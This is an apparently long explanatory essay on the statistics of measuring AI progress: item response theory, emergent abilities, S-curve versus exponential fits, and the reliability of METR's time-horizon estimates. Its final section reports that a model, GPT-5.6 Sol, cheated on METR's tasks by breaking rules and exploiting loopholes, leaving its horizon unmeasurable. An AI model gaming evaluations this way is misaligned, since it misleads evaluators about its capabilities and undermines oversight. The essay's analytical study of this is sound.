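For this they used LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems. Their data cover 66 models and 1,055 problems, which people had labelled easy, medium or hard without reference to the models' results. They estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems alone and held it fixed. They then fitted the results on the 350 hard problems:

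log-odds of success = α × ability − difficulty + δ (δ for newer models only)

Here α measures how sharply hard problems separate strong models from weak ones, relative to the other problems, and δ is the extra gain of models released since September 2024. With α set to 1, meaning that hard problems separate models as sharply as the rest, δ was about +0.40 logits after a small correction for bias. A gain of that size raises the share of hard problems solved from about 18% to 25%. Predictions of the newer models' results on hard problems based on the easier ones would therefore have been too low.

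The effect was reasonably robust to the choice of problems and models, but less so to the choice of developers. Resampling individual models gave an interval from 0.09 to 0.60, while resampling developers, with each developer's models kept together, gave an interval that included zero. Leaving out OpenAI's models reduced the uncorrected estimate from 0.45 to 0.15. An extra gain on hard problems is therefore well supported for this collection of models, but the evidence that it extends beyond OpenAI is weak.

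### Why the extra gain is hard to isolate

Meng and colleagues set α by hand because the data could not determine α and δ together. The newer models tend to be the more able ones, so if hard problems separate strong models from weak ones especially sharply (a high α), newer models will do better on them even without an extra gain (δ). If α is low, the same results require a larger δ. Many combinations fit almost equally well, and when they tried to estimate both at once, even the sign of δ depended on the starting values.

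They therefore reported δ for several values of α. It is +1.35 logits if α is 0.55, +0.74 if α is 0.83 and +0.40 if α is 1, and it falls to zero when α reaches about 1.22. They describe 0.83 as their best estimate from the data and 1 as the cautious choice. But in their simulation, the kind of fit that produced the 0.83 also returned 0.83 when the true value was 1. Setting α to 1 may therefore be realistic rather than cautious, and the +0.40 may be less conservative than it seems.

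A simpler check would hide the effect: fit a statistical model without δ to all the problems, then see whether newer AI models do better on the hard ones than it predicts. In a simulation with a true extra gain of 0.5 logits, this check recovered only 0.016. The fit had already accounted for the newer models' success by raising their estimated abilities and by making the hard problems look easier and better at separating strong models from weak ones.

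LiveCodeBench also avoids a problem that affects METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified. On those tests, a model works inside a harness, the software that lets it use tools and proceed in several steps. Developers and evaluators usually run new models in new harnesses, so a higher score may come from the model or the harness. Meng and colleagues found an extra gain of 9.0 points a year on METR's hardest tasks but could not attribute it to the models. When they restricted the comparison to a single harness that evaluators had used both before and after September 2024, only one newer model remained in the hardest group, and it wasn't a reasoning model. On SWE-bench Verified, the extra gain was 2.3 points a year and not statistically significant.

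Rerunning old models in new harnesses would separate the effect of better models from the effect of better harnesses, but developers no longer offer the leading closed models from before September 2024. On LiveCodeBench, models write code directly from the problem statement, with no harness, so the extra gain comes from the models. But the newer models differ from the older ones in several ways, including their training, their scale and how much they compute before answering. The comparison doesn't show which of these differences mattered, and it covers only short, fully specified programming problems.

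### Leaving the floor and the dispute over emergent abilities

Steady growth in ability looks like a sudden take-off when scores leave the floor. Suppose the eight-model example also included five earlier models, with abilities from −7 to −3. Their expected scores would be 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.7%, 1.8% and 4.7%. The score stays below 5% for two years, then rises to 50% in the next year and a half, although ability grows by two logits a year the whole time.

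Leaving out the zeros makes the estimated trend too flat because it overestimates the ability of early models. A model of ability −6 has a 61% chance of solving none of the 200 tasks. If it solves one, its score of 0.5% implies an ability of −5.3. *Comparing Tobit and Two-Part Hurdle Models for Semi-Continuous Longitudinal Data* (2026) shows a similar bias in simulated medical data, where a standard model that used only the positive values performed poorly.

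In AI research, the best-known dispute about such take-offs began in 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", abilities absent in smaller language models but present in larger ones. Google Research's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* gives several of their examples. On multi-step arithmetic, models did no better than chance until their training used more than about 10²² arithmetic operations. On a test of what a word means in context, the threshold was about 10²⁴. No model improved smoothly on these tasks. According to *Emergence* (2025), Wei and colleagues listed 137 such abilities.

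In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo attributed the jumps to the choice of metric. Suppose an answer counts only if all ten of its steps are correct, and a model has the same independent chance of getting each step right. As that chance rises from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the share of correct answers goes from 0.1% to 0.6%, 2.8%, 10.7% and 34.9%. The model improves evenly on each step, but its score rises slowly at first and then steeply. Schaeffer and colleagues found that many of the reported jumps disappeared when they used smoother metrics or better statistics.

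Another explanation is that the improvement on the task is real but comes from more general skills that grew smoothly. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports the argument that larger models become predictably better at using examples in a prompt, and that further training to follow instructions adds to the effect.

Later work found jumps that the choice of metric does not explain. Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), concluded that abilities appear once a model's pre-training loss (its error in predicting text) falls to a certain level. The threshold remained when they used continuous metrics. So performance on a task could improve suddenly even if loss follows a smooth trend.

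*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes within single training runs. Several continuous measures of the models' output, including word length and vocabulary, shifted together, so the changes are hard to attribute to any one metric. But the models were small, and a jump during one model's training may not appear as a jump between successive releases.

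A more recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. It cites sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations, and says it is still unclear which changes in behaviour reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms. A sudden rise from zero on a pass-or-fail benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a jump in ability. But a statistical model that assumes smooth growth can't rule out a jump either, because it would fit a steady rise to the scores even if ability had jumped.

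## Can a fitted curve tell continued growth from levelling off?

Scores level off at a test's ceiling even if ability keeps rising, as in the eight-model example. Ability may have a limit too, but nobody knows where it is or how close current models are to it. If ability in the example had stopped rising at +1, scores would have stayed at 73.1%, far below the ceiling, and the flat line would have reflected a real halt in progress.

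METR's time horizon has no ceiling, at least in principle, because task length has no maximum. If time horizons levelled off while the test still included longer tasks, the cause would be in the models. Forecasters have therefore fitted S-curves to time horizons to see whether growth is about to slow. The logistic formula is the same as before, but here it describes how capability changes over time instead of how ability translates into a score.

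### Why early data cannot locate a plateau

A logistic growth curve has the form

L(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t₀)))

where K is the plateau, r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the midpoint, the date at which the curve reaches half its plateau. The midpoint is also the inflection point, where the yearly gains stop growing and start to shrink. Well before the midpoint, the exponential term is much larger than 1, so dropping the 1 hardly changes the result:

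L(t) ≈ K·exp(−r·t₀) · exp(r·t)

This is plain exponential growth. Early data show how fast the curve rises, which gives r, and how high it is, which gives the product K·exp(−r·t₀). They don't give K or t₀ separately. Someone who makes the plateau ten times as high can keep the product the same by moving the midpoint ln(10)/r later, which is 2.3 years if r is 1 per year. The table compares two such curves with a pure exponential:

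| Years from the first curve's midpoint | Plateau 100 | Plateau 1,000, midpoint 2.3 years later | No plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| −3 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| −2 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 13.5 |
| −1 | 26.9 | 35.5 | 36.8 |
| 0 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| +3 | 95 | 668 | 2,009 |

The two S-curves differ by less than 5% until three years before the first of them reaches its midpoint. Six years later, one is seven times as high as the other.

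The proportional growth rate of an S-curve is r(1 − L/K), where L is the current level, K is the plateau and r is the initial growth rate. A curve at 5% of its plateau is growing only 5% more slowly than at the start, and measurement error can easily hide such a small change.

A good exponential fit is also weak evidence against a plateau. Suppose we take eleven points from the first S-curve, without measurement error, at half-year intervals from six years to one year before its midpoint. A straight line through their logarithms accounts for 99.9% of the variation (R² = 0.999). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports an R² of at least 0.96 for the exponential trend in METR's horizons. An exponential could fit an S-curve at least that well up to a year before the curve's midpoint.

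### The same problem in epidemics

In the simplest models of an epidemic, the total number of infections follows an S-curve whose plateau is the size of the population. Suppose 100 people are infected and the number doubles every week at first. Half the population is infected after 6.6 weeks in a town of 10,000 and after 13.3 weeks in a city of a million. But after three weeks the totals are 748 and 799, a difference that ordinary reporting errors would hide.

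Epidemiologists can do better than this because they can look up the population. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* compares their position with that of AI forecasters. Epidemiologists can forecast an epidemic if they know how quickly the disease spreads, how likely people are to recover and how many people can catch it. AI forecasters know some of the corresponding facts, such as what data centres cost, but they don't know how long researchers will keep finding new methods, and they can't look up the value of K.

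### An S-curve for METR's time horizons

In February 2026, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They used the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. A single S-curve fitted to these horizons has its midpoint on 6 June 2025. If that curve is right, growth was already slowing when they wrote.

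They also fitted a model with two parts, because they think reasoning training gave AI a second wave of growth just as the first was fading:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

In the fit, base ability and reasoning ability follow separate S-curves over time, and the reasoning term counts only for models trained to reason. The fitted midpoints are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Two comparison fits replace both S-curves, the first with exponentials and the second with splines, which are flexible curves made of polynomial pieces.

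The table gives each curve's error on the same horizons used to fit it. The parameter counts cover only the trend, and the last column is the square root of the error, assuming the horizons are in minutes.

| Curve | Parameters | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One S-curve | 3 | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two parts, S-curves | 6 | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 2 | 340 | 18 minutes |
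| Two parts, splines | 14 | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two parts, exponentials | 6 | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single S-curve has by far the lowest error in the table, but the comparison favours it because Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimise that error. METR fits its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, and the two-part models were fitted to the successes and failures on individual tasks. The choice of what to fit has a large effect on the error. The two-part exponential in the bottom row becomes METR's exponential when γ₂ is zero, so it could have matched that curve's error, but its error is more than eight times as large.

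Measuring error in minutes also gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. A five-minute error is larger than GPT-4's entire horizon of about four minutes, but less than 5% of o3's horizon of about 110 minutes. On a logarithmic scale, the error on GPT-4 would count for far more. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with METR's curve isn't fair, that their fitted models have more parameters than METR's, and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it.

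The fairest comparison in the table is between the two-part model with S-curves and the one with exponentials, since both have six parameters and are fitted the same way. The S-curves do much better. But neither model can show that a plateau is coming, because the choice of curve determines whether the model predicts one. If an S-curve is chosen, progress must eventually level off, and the data can only be used to estimate when. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this. In their model, progress levels off unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, and they leave it to experts in the field to judge how likely one is.

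They also prove that the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as one curve after another passes its midpoint, and levels off after the last. A series of separate advances could therefore look like one long exponential. The growth rate of such a product can only fall, but the "1 +" in the fitted model lets the growth rate rise for a while when reasoning arrives, a case the theorem does not cover.

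They call continued exponential growth plausible and say that data alone cannot rule out either view. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a firmer title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but in the abstract they still describe their goal as showing how fragile the exponential forecasts are.

METR interprets its data differently. In January 2026, it described a steady exponential increase and said that the models it had measured during 2025 were consistent with the historical trend (METR, 2026). Ge and colleagues say METR claims that a fitted S-curve has its inflection far in the future. But in the current version of its paper, METR calls it "essentially impossible to predict" when or whether horizons will plateau. METR fits a curve with two parameters because, with only 12 leading models, it expects a more complicated curve to fit noise.

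### How the projected plateau has fared

An S-curve can at most double after its midpoint. The single S-curve passes close to the measured horizons, which were a little under two hours in mid-2025, so its plateau must be between three and four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had already exceeded that. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), by someone who now works at METR, its horizon of about five hours was the longest measured as of mid-January 2026. The model is not among the 15 that Ge and colleagues used.

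Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, had a measured horizon of about 12 hours (719 minutes). Astral Codex Ten shows the next model released after the analysis plotted against the fitted curve, and ranks the paper first in a "hall of fame" of trends that forecasters wrongly expected to flatten. METR had meanwhile enlarged its test from 170 to 228 tasks, and measurements of horizons this long are very uncertain, but neither seems enough to explain a threefold gap.

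The result also fit steady exponential growth poorly. If horizons had doubled every seven months from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, they would have reached about five hours by February 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that its author's January forecasts had proved much too conservative by February.

The two-part model is harder to judge because its projection stays close to METR's until about 3 July 2026 and levels off only after that. METR's chart ended before then, in May 2026, with Claude Mythos, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). The 12-hour result suggests that the growth projected by the two-part model was too slow, but there are no later horizons to test the plateau. Refitting the model with the new results can also give a higher plateau and a later midpoint, as the derivation shows.

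A fitted turning point at the very end of the data is especially suspect, because a much earlier one would be visible in the data and a much later one would leave the data looking exponential. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, fitted a sum of S-curves to the yearly running total of notable AI systems, using data up to 2023, and dated the fastest growth of the current wave to around 2024. Their forecast is about the number of systems people build, not how capable those systems are.

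Astral Codex Ten also lists United Nations projections of birth rates and official forecasts of solar power, which kept predicting that a trend was about to flatten when it wasn't. These failures are hand-picked, and the same essay includes a chart of airspeed records, which did level off at about 3,500 km/h.

For those who don't trust any model of AI progress, the essay recommends Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process we know nothing about will last about as long again as it already has. If the trend began in 2019, this gives another seven years, with a 22% chance that it ends within two (1 − 7/9). The answer depends heavily on the starting date. If the current trend began with the first reasoning models, say a year and a half ago, the chance that it ends within two years is 57%.

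### Letting a statistical criterion choose the curve

Statisticians often compare curves by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which falls as the fit gets closer and rises with each extra parameter. A lower AIC is better, but differences of less than about 2 mean little. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used AIC to compare three curves fitted to the record scores on five benchmarks. The Gompertz curve in the table is an asymmetrical S-curve.

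| Benchmark | Points | AIC, logistic | AIC, Gompertz | AIC, straight line | Plateau of the preferred curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 | 94% |
| GSM8K | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 | none |
| MATH | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 | none |
| HumanEval | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 | 104% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 | 92% |

The two S-curves perform almost equally well on every benchmark. A straight line is clearly best on MATH, and an S-curve is clearly best on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but no other result is clear.

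All these scores must level off because none can exceed 100%, but AIC ranks a straight line first on two of the benchmarks and a curve with a plateau of 104% first on a third. With so few points, the top-ranked curve is just a convenient description of the past. If Krakauer used the plain criterion, as the label suggests, the usual correction for small samples would rank the straight line first on all five, including GPQA Diamond, because the S-curves have four parameters and the line has two. Where an S-curve does rank first, its plateau is an estimate of the limit on the score, not of a limit on ability.

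Testing curves on data not used to fit them is a stricter check. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to the earlier part of each of four series, including the logarithm of METR's horizons, and measured how well they predicted the next six months. It then extended the data by one model and repeated the test. On three of the four series, including METR's, the best curve was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line rising two to three times as fast. The fourth series, from a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

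This is evidence against a single S-curve for METR's horizons, because the growth rate of an S-curve never rises. It is weaker evidence about a future plateau, because none of the eight curves levels off and only those made of two straight lines could have shown any slowdown. Several of the accelerating curves also predicted about equally well on any given series, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. Some of these curves diverge widely when extended into the future. One of the eight was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

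METR found steady growth, Ge and colleagues found a slowdown, and Epoch AI found an acceleration, all in largely the same horizons. They disagree partly because they considered different curves and partly because they measured the errors on different scales.

### Acceleration depends on the scale

In the eight-model example, ability grows steadily in logits, while the odds of success grow exponentially, from 0.14 to 148. The last model adds 94 to the odds, more than all the earlier steps combined, but it raises the success rate by only 1.1 percentage points, the smallest gain in the series. All three scales rank the models in the same order, and each can be calculated exactly from the others, yet progress looks steady in logits, accelerating in odds and close to levelling off in percentages.

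If the data only show which of two models is better, no scale of ability is more correct than another. For any series of models that keeps improving, we can even choose a scale on which progress is perfectly steady, by labelling each level of ability with the date a model first reached it.

Some findings do not depend on the scale. If one developer's models reach every level a year after another's, the lag is a year on any scale. If one developer takes half as long as another to get from the level of GPT-4 to that of GPT-5, it was twice as fast over that stretch on any scale. If the rate changes suddenly, for example by doubling overnight, it changes by the same factor on every smooth scale, because changing the scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same number. A gradual speed-up may disappear on another scale, and with a handful of models a year, it is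 hard to tell a gradual speed-up from a sudden one.

To say that progress in AI is speeding up, we need a scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree does on a thermometer. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that no measure of general AI capability has such a unit. A footballer's sprint times have one, but they are only loosely related to how good a player he is. Benchmark scores, and any ability estimated from them, are likewise only loosely related to general capability.

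IRT gets its unit from the assumed response curve. Lewis cites Ho and colleagues, who replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at the top and bottom. The two fitted the benchmark data about equally well, with R² of 0.864 and 0.868. Better data can sometimes settle the choice. Chess ratings, for example, switched to the logistic curve because it predicted more accurately how often weak players beat strong ones. For AI benchmarks, the equivalent evidence would come from scores near 0% and 100%, where faulty answer keys and small numbers of failures make the data least reliable.

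Lewis does not think the choice of curve changes the broad picture much. He worries more that the tests change. Benchmarks that reward reasoning became common around the same time as reasoning models, so a break in the trend in 2024 could partly reflect a change in the measuring scale. The argument about sudden changes does not help here, because it assumes a smooth scale.

An earlier post on the same forum makes the related point that the designers of a single benchmark decide how many tasks to include at each level of difficulty, and that a cluster of similar tasks turns a small improvement into a large jump in the score. The post advises readers to use such scores to rank models but not to extend the trend lines, and to prefer measures with a natural unit, such as human working time or the profits that AI agents earn.

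### Human time and money as units

A unit from outside the test fixes the scale. Nguyen and Fithian see using such a unit as the key idea of the time horizon. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calls human time a "common currency" for comparing very different kinds of tasks. If horizons double every seven months, they grow exponentially in hours, and relabelling the axis can't change that.

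But a unit can be well defined without being proportional to what people mean by capability. Lewis compares Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 293 minutes, to Opus 4.6, with 719. Measured in minutes, this one update was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which he finds absurd. It was 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 between GPT-2's two seconds and Opus 4.5. He suspects that the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty, in which case doublings are closer to equal steps in ability. But doublings may not be equal steps either, since Nguyen and Fithian estimate that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI.

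A commenter on Lewis's post argues that the steady rise of the Epoch Capabilities Index and the exponential rise of time horizons measure the same progress in different units. Lewis agrees that the graphs show essentially the same picture. So someone who cites the index as evidence of steady progress may agree on the facts with someone who cites time horizons as evidence of explosive progress.

Lewis considers economic measures the least bad because people care about them directly. A doubling of unemployment matters in itself, whereas an index value of 300 needs interpretation. Another commenter agrees that revenue is a good measure, but notes that, on its current trend, Anthropic's revenue would equal that of the rest of the world economy in about three years. Revenue is unusual in that forecasters know roughly where its limit is, much as epidemiologists know the population of a town, so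 they can be confident that its exponential growth will slow and can say roughly by when.

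## How far can METR's time horizon be trusted near the end of its task suite?

METR's time horizon is measured in human working time, a unit that doesn't depend on the test. But METR can measure a horizon only with tasks of about that length, and none of its tasks takes a person more than 30 hours. In early 2026, leading models began to solve some of the longest tasks, and the estimates became much less certain.

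### How METR calculates a horizon

METR describes each AI system by two numbers, a horizon h and a slope β. If a task takes a skilled person time t, the system's chance of solving it is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

This is the same logistic curve, with β·ln(h) as the system's ability and β·ln(t) as the task's difficulty. Ordinary item response theory estimates a task's difficulty from the AI systems' results, whereas METR bases it on how long people take to complete the task.

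When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The chance is 80% when (t/h)^β equals 1/4, which gives

80% horizon = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

The 50% and 80% horizons are closer together when the curve is steeper. The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and a tenth if β is 0.6. The slope also determines how much the horizon grows with ability. A gain of one logit, the step between models in the eight-model example, multiplies the horizon by 2.7 if β is 1 and by 5.3 if β is 0.6. Steady growth in ability therefore appears as exponential growth in the horizon.

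METR typically runs each system eight times on each task. For each system separately, it chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks. To get the 95% interval, it repeats the fit on random resamples of the task families, tasks and attempts.

A system's repeated attempts at a task tend to have the same result, so they add less information than independent attempts would and are no substitute for more tasks. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if attempts were independent, a system's attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases. The actual share is 83%. For example, METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

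### Few long tasks, and fewer measured ones

METR's enlarged suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It includes 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. METR timed people completing only five of those 31, and relies on estimates of how long a person would need for the other 26. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

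A horizon has a firm upper limit only if the system fails often enough on tasks longer than the horizon. As systems get closer to the end of the suite, there are fewer such tasks and the intervals widen:

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes | 1.8 |
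| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours | 5.5 |

The first four rows are METR's values from January 2026, and the interval for Opus 4.6 comes from Lee. The added long tasks clearly helped with Opus 4.5, whose upper limit on the old suite was 4.4 times the estimate. They were not enough for Opus 4.6, released in February. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed that model's estimate, which he remembered as about 14.5 hours, to something like eight or 20 hours.

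### Why doing better on easy tasks can lower the estimate

Near the end of the suite, a system's horizon depends surprisingly heavily on how it does on very short tasks. Suppose a system solves 75% of three-hour tasks, and there are few longer tasks to test it on. Two curves that fit this result equally well give very different horizons:

| | Steep curve (β = 1) | Shallow curve (β = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
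| Success on one-minute tasks | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| Success on three-hour tasks | 75% | 75% |
| 50% horizon | 9 hours | 18.7 hours |
| Success on 24-hour tasks | 27% | 46% |

A failure on a one-minute task is about eight times as probable under the shallow curve as under the steep one. A few such failures can therefore make the shallow curve the better fit and raise the estimated horizon toward 18.7 hours, even though they are almost no evidence about performance on 24-hour tasks. This also means that the estimated horizon falls if the system stops making careless mistakes on easy tasks.

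Results on 24-hour tasks would show which curve is right, but separating 27% from 46% by two standard errors would take about 25 independent tasks of that length. METR has 31 tasks for the whole range above eight hours.

In a research note of March 2026, Alexander Barry of METR showed that this happens with real data. He changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, which it had not actually done. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, but its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, because the steeper curve brings the two horizons closer together. Opus 4.6 was the only model he checked whose 50% horizon fell much, probably because its horizon is closest to the end of the suite.

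### One model, many estimates

Barry wrote the note after METR had found an error in its method. Until 3 March 2026, the fitting procedure penalised steep slopes (a technique called regularisation), and this made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong system, most tasks are shorter than its 50% horizon, so a shallower curve through those results reaches 50% later and the estimate is too high. For a weak system, most tasks are longer than its horizon, and the same error makes the estimate too low.

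Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally raised the 80% horizons. The error had also made growth look slightly too fast, because it pushed the estimates for weak and strong models apart. The effect on the long-run trend is small, because horizons doubled nearly eight times from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 and 20% is only about a quarter of one doubling.

Barry then tried other reasonable ways to analyse the same results. He capped the chance of success at 99.5%, so that occasional failures on trivial tasks would no longer distort the curve. He also tried curves that approach 100% more slowly, fits that give extreme probabilities less influence, and flexible curves with no fixed formula. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons from these methods varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of about two.

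He compared the methods by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting a system's results on it from the rest. A logistic curve with a single slope shared by all systems predicted best, so the data are too sparse to estimate each system's slope reliably. With the shared slope, the estimated horizon of Opus 4.6 is about 8.3 hours, roughly 30% below METR's headline figure.

The choice of tasks made a larger difference. The problem statements and solutions for 34 of the 228 tasks are public, so a developer could have trained a model on them. Without those tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. For other models, the change is generally within 5–10%.

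Nearly all of the drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks. Opus 4.6 always solved one task that Opus 4.5 had always failed, and its success rate on two others was 86% or 100%, up from 25% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. RE-Bench tasks involve optimising something, which Opus 4.6 is particularly good at. Barry therefore suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can matter.

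Errors in the task lengths are harder to correct. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated the lengths of the tasks it recorded as longest, just as the top scorers on a noisy exam were probably lucky. This would inflate the horizons of the strongest models.

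To estimate the effect, he added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to lengths with no noise. This reduced the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, though he could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%. As a simpler check, he capped all lengths at eight hours. Recent models' horizons fell by only 10–15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so a few tasks with wildly overestimated lengths can't be the main reason for the high values.

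The alternatives for Opus 4.6 are:

| Method | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's method with the regularisation error | about 14.5 hours |
| Corrected method | 12 hours |
| Corrected, with success on every task under 15 minutes | 9 hours |
| Shared slope | about 8.3 hours |
| Corrected for noise in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5.3 hours |

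METR's published value for Opus 4.5 at about the same time was 4.9 hours, so the apparent advance to Opus 4.6 ranges from more than a doubling to almost nothing. The comparison in the last row is unfair to Opus 4.6, however, because the same corrections would also change the value for Opus 4.5 somewhat. All the values for Opus 4.6 lie within the interval of 5 to 66 hours. Barry considers task selection a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these analytical choices.

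Most of his alternatives lower the horizons of recent models, but other choices would raise them. METR calculates task lengths only from successful attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) also included failed attempts, which raised horizons by 28–47%. A task that someone gives up on after six hours may well take longer than that to complete. Thomas Kwa of METR defends leaving failed attempts out, arguing that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length.

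### Is a longer task always harder?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the same 228 tasks with results from 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve f, which can bend but never falls as tasks get longer:

log-odds of success = ability − β · f(log of human time)

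All 26 systems share the same f and β. A second version also lets tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, allows for similarities within a family, and takes into account that repeated attempts tend to have the same result.

In both versions, f rises almost in a straight line over most of the range but is nearly flat from two to 30 minutes. In that stretch, human time is a poor predictor of how hard a task is for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

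To check whether the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from a fit to the other four. On their 12 measures of prediction quality, the straight line with a shared slope, which Barry had found to predict best, beat METR's separate slopes on 11. On average, both curved versions beat the shared straight line on all 12. This improvement came largely from systems with horizons of two to 15 minutes, and for most individual systems it was too small to distinguish from chance.

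The three fits nearly coincide for the strongest systems. The curved fits thus improve the estimates for GPT-4-era models but do little to determine the horizon of a model near the end of the suite.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the systems' estimated abilities without converting them into human time. After rescaling, the leading systems' abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart is therefore a good record of ability on these tasks, even where its values in minutes are questionable.

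The nearly straight relation between task length and difficulty may not continue beyond 30 hours. If difficulty hardly rose between 30 and 300 hours, a small gain in ability would multiply the horizon by ten, whereas if it rose very steeply, even a large gain would barely change the horizon. A straight-line fit would not reveal either case, and results on shorter tasks cannot show which is right. Even within the current range of lengths, the relation doesn't hold for every kind of work. Nguyen and Fithian point out that when METR applied its method to questions about videos, the time humans needed was only weakly related to AI success.

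### Estimates beyond the longest tasks

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite. The Decoder reported the estimate for Mythos as at least 16 hours. Like a perfect score, this provides only a lower limit. The horizon could be 20 hours or 200, so the estimate can confirm that the trend has reached 16 hours but not how fast it is rising.

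METR's next attempt, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had an additional problem. In a post that OpenAI had the right to review and approve, METR (2026) reported that the model tried to cheat more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains, METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. R&D World gives the horizons under three ways of handling these attempts:

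| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours (95% interval 13–11,400) |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

The most accurate way to score the cheating attempts depends on how the model would have done if it couldn't cheat. If it cheated mainly on tasks it could not solve honestly, counting those attempts as failures is about right. If it cheated because a shortcut was convenient, counting them as failures underestimates its horizon. Discarding the attempts is safe only if they resemble the others, and doing so removed data from some of the most informative tasks. To settle the question, METR would have to close the loopholes and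 test the model again, since more runs under the same conditions would not resolve it.

The two higher values also lie far beyond the longest task in the suite. A horizon of 270 hours is nine times that task's length, so it depends entirely on the assumption that the fitted curve keeps its shape beyond the tasks tested.

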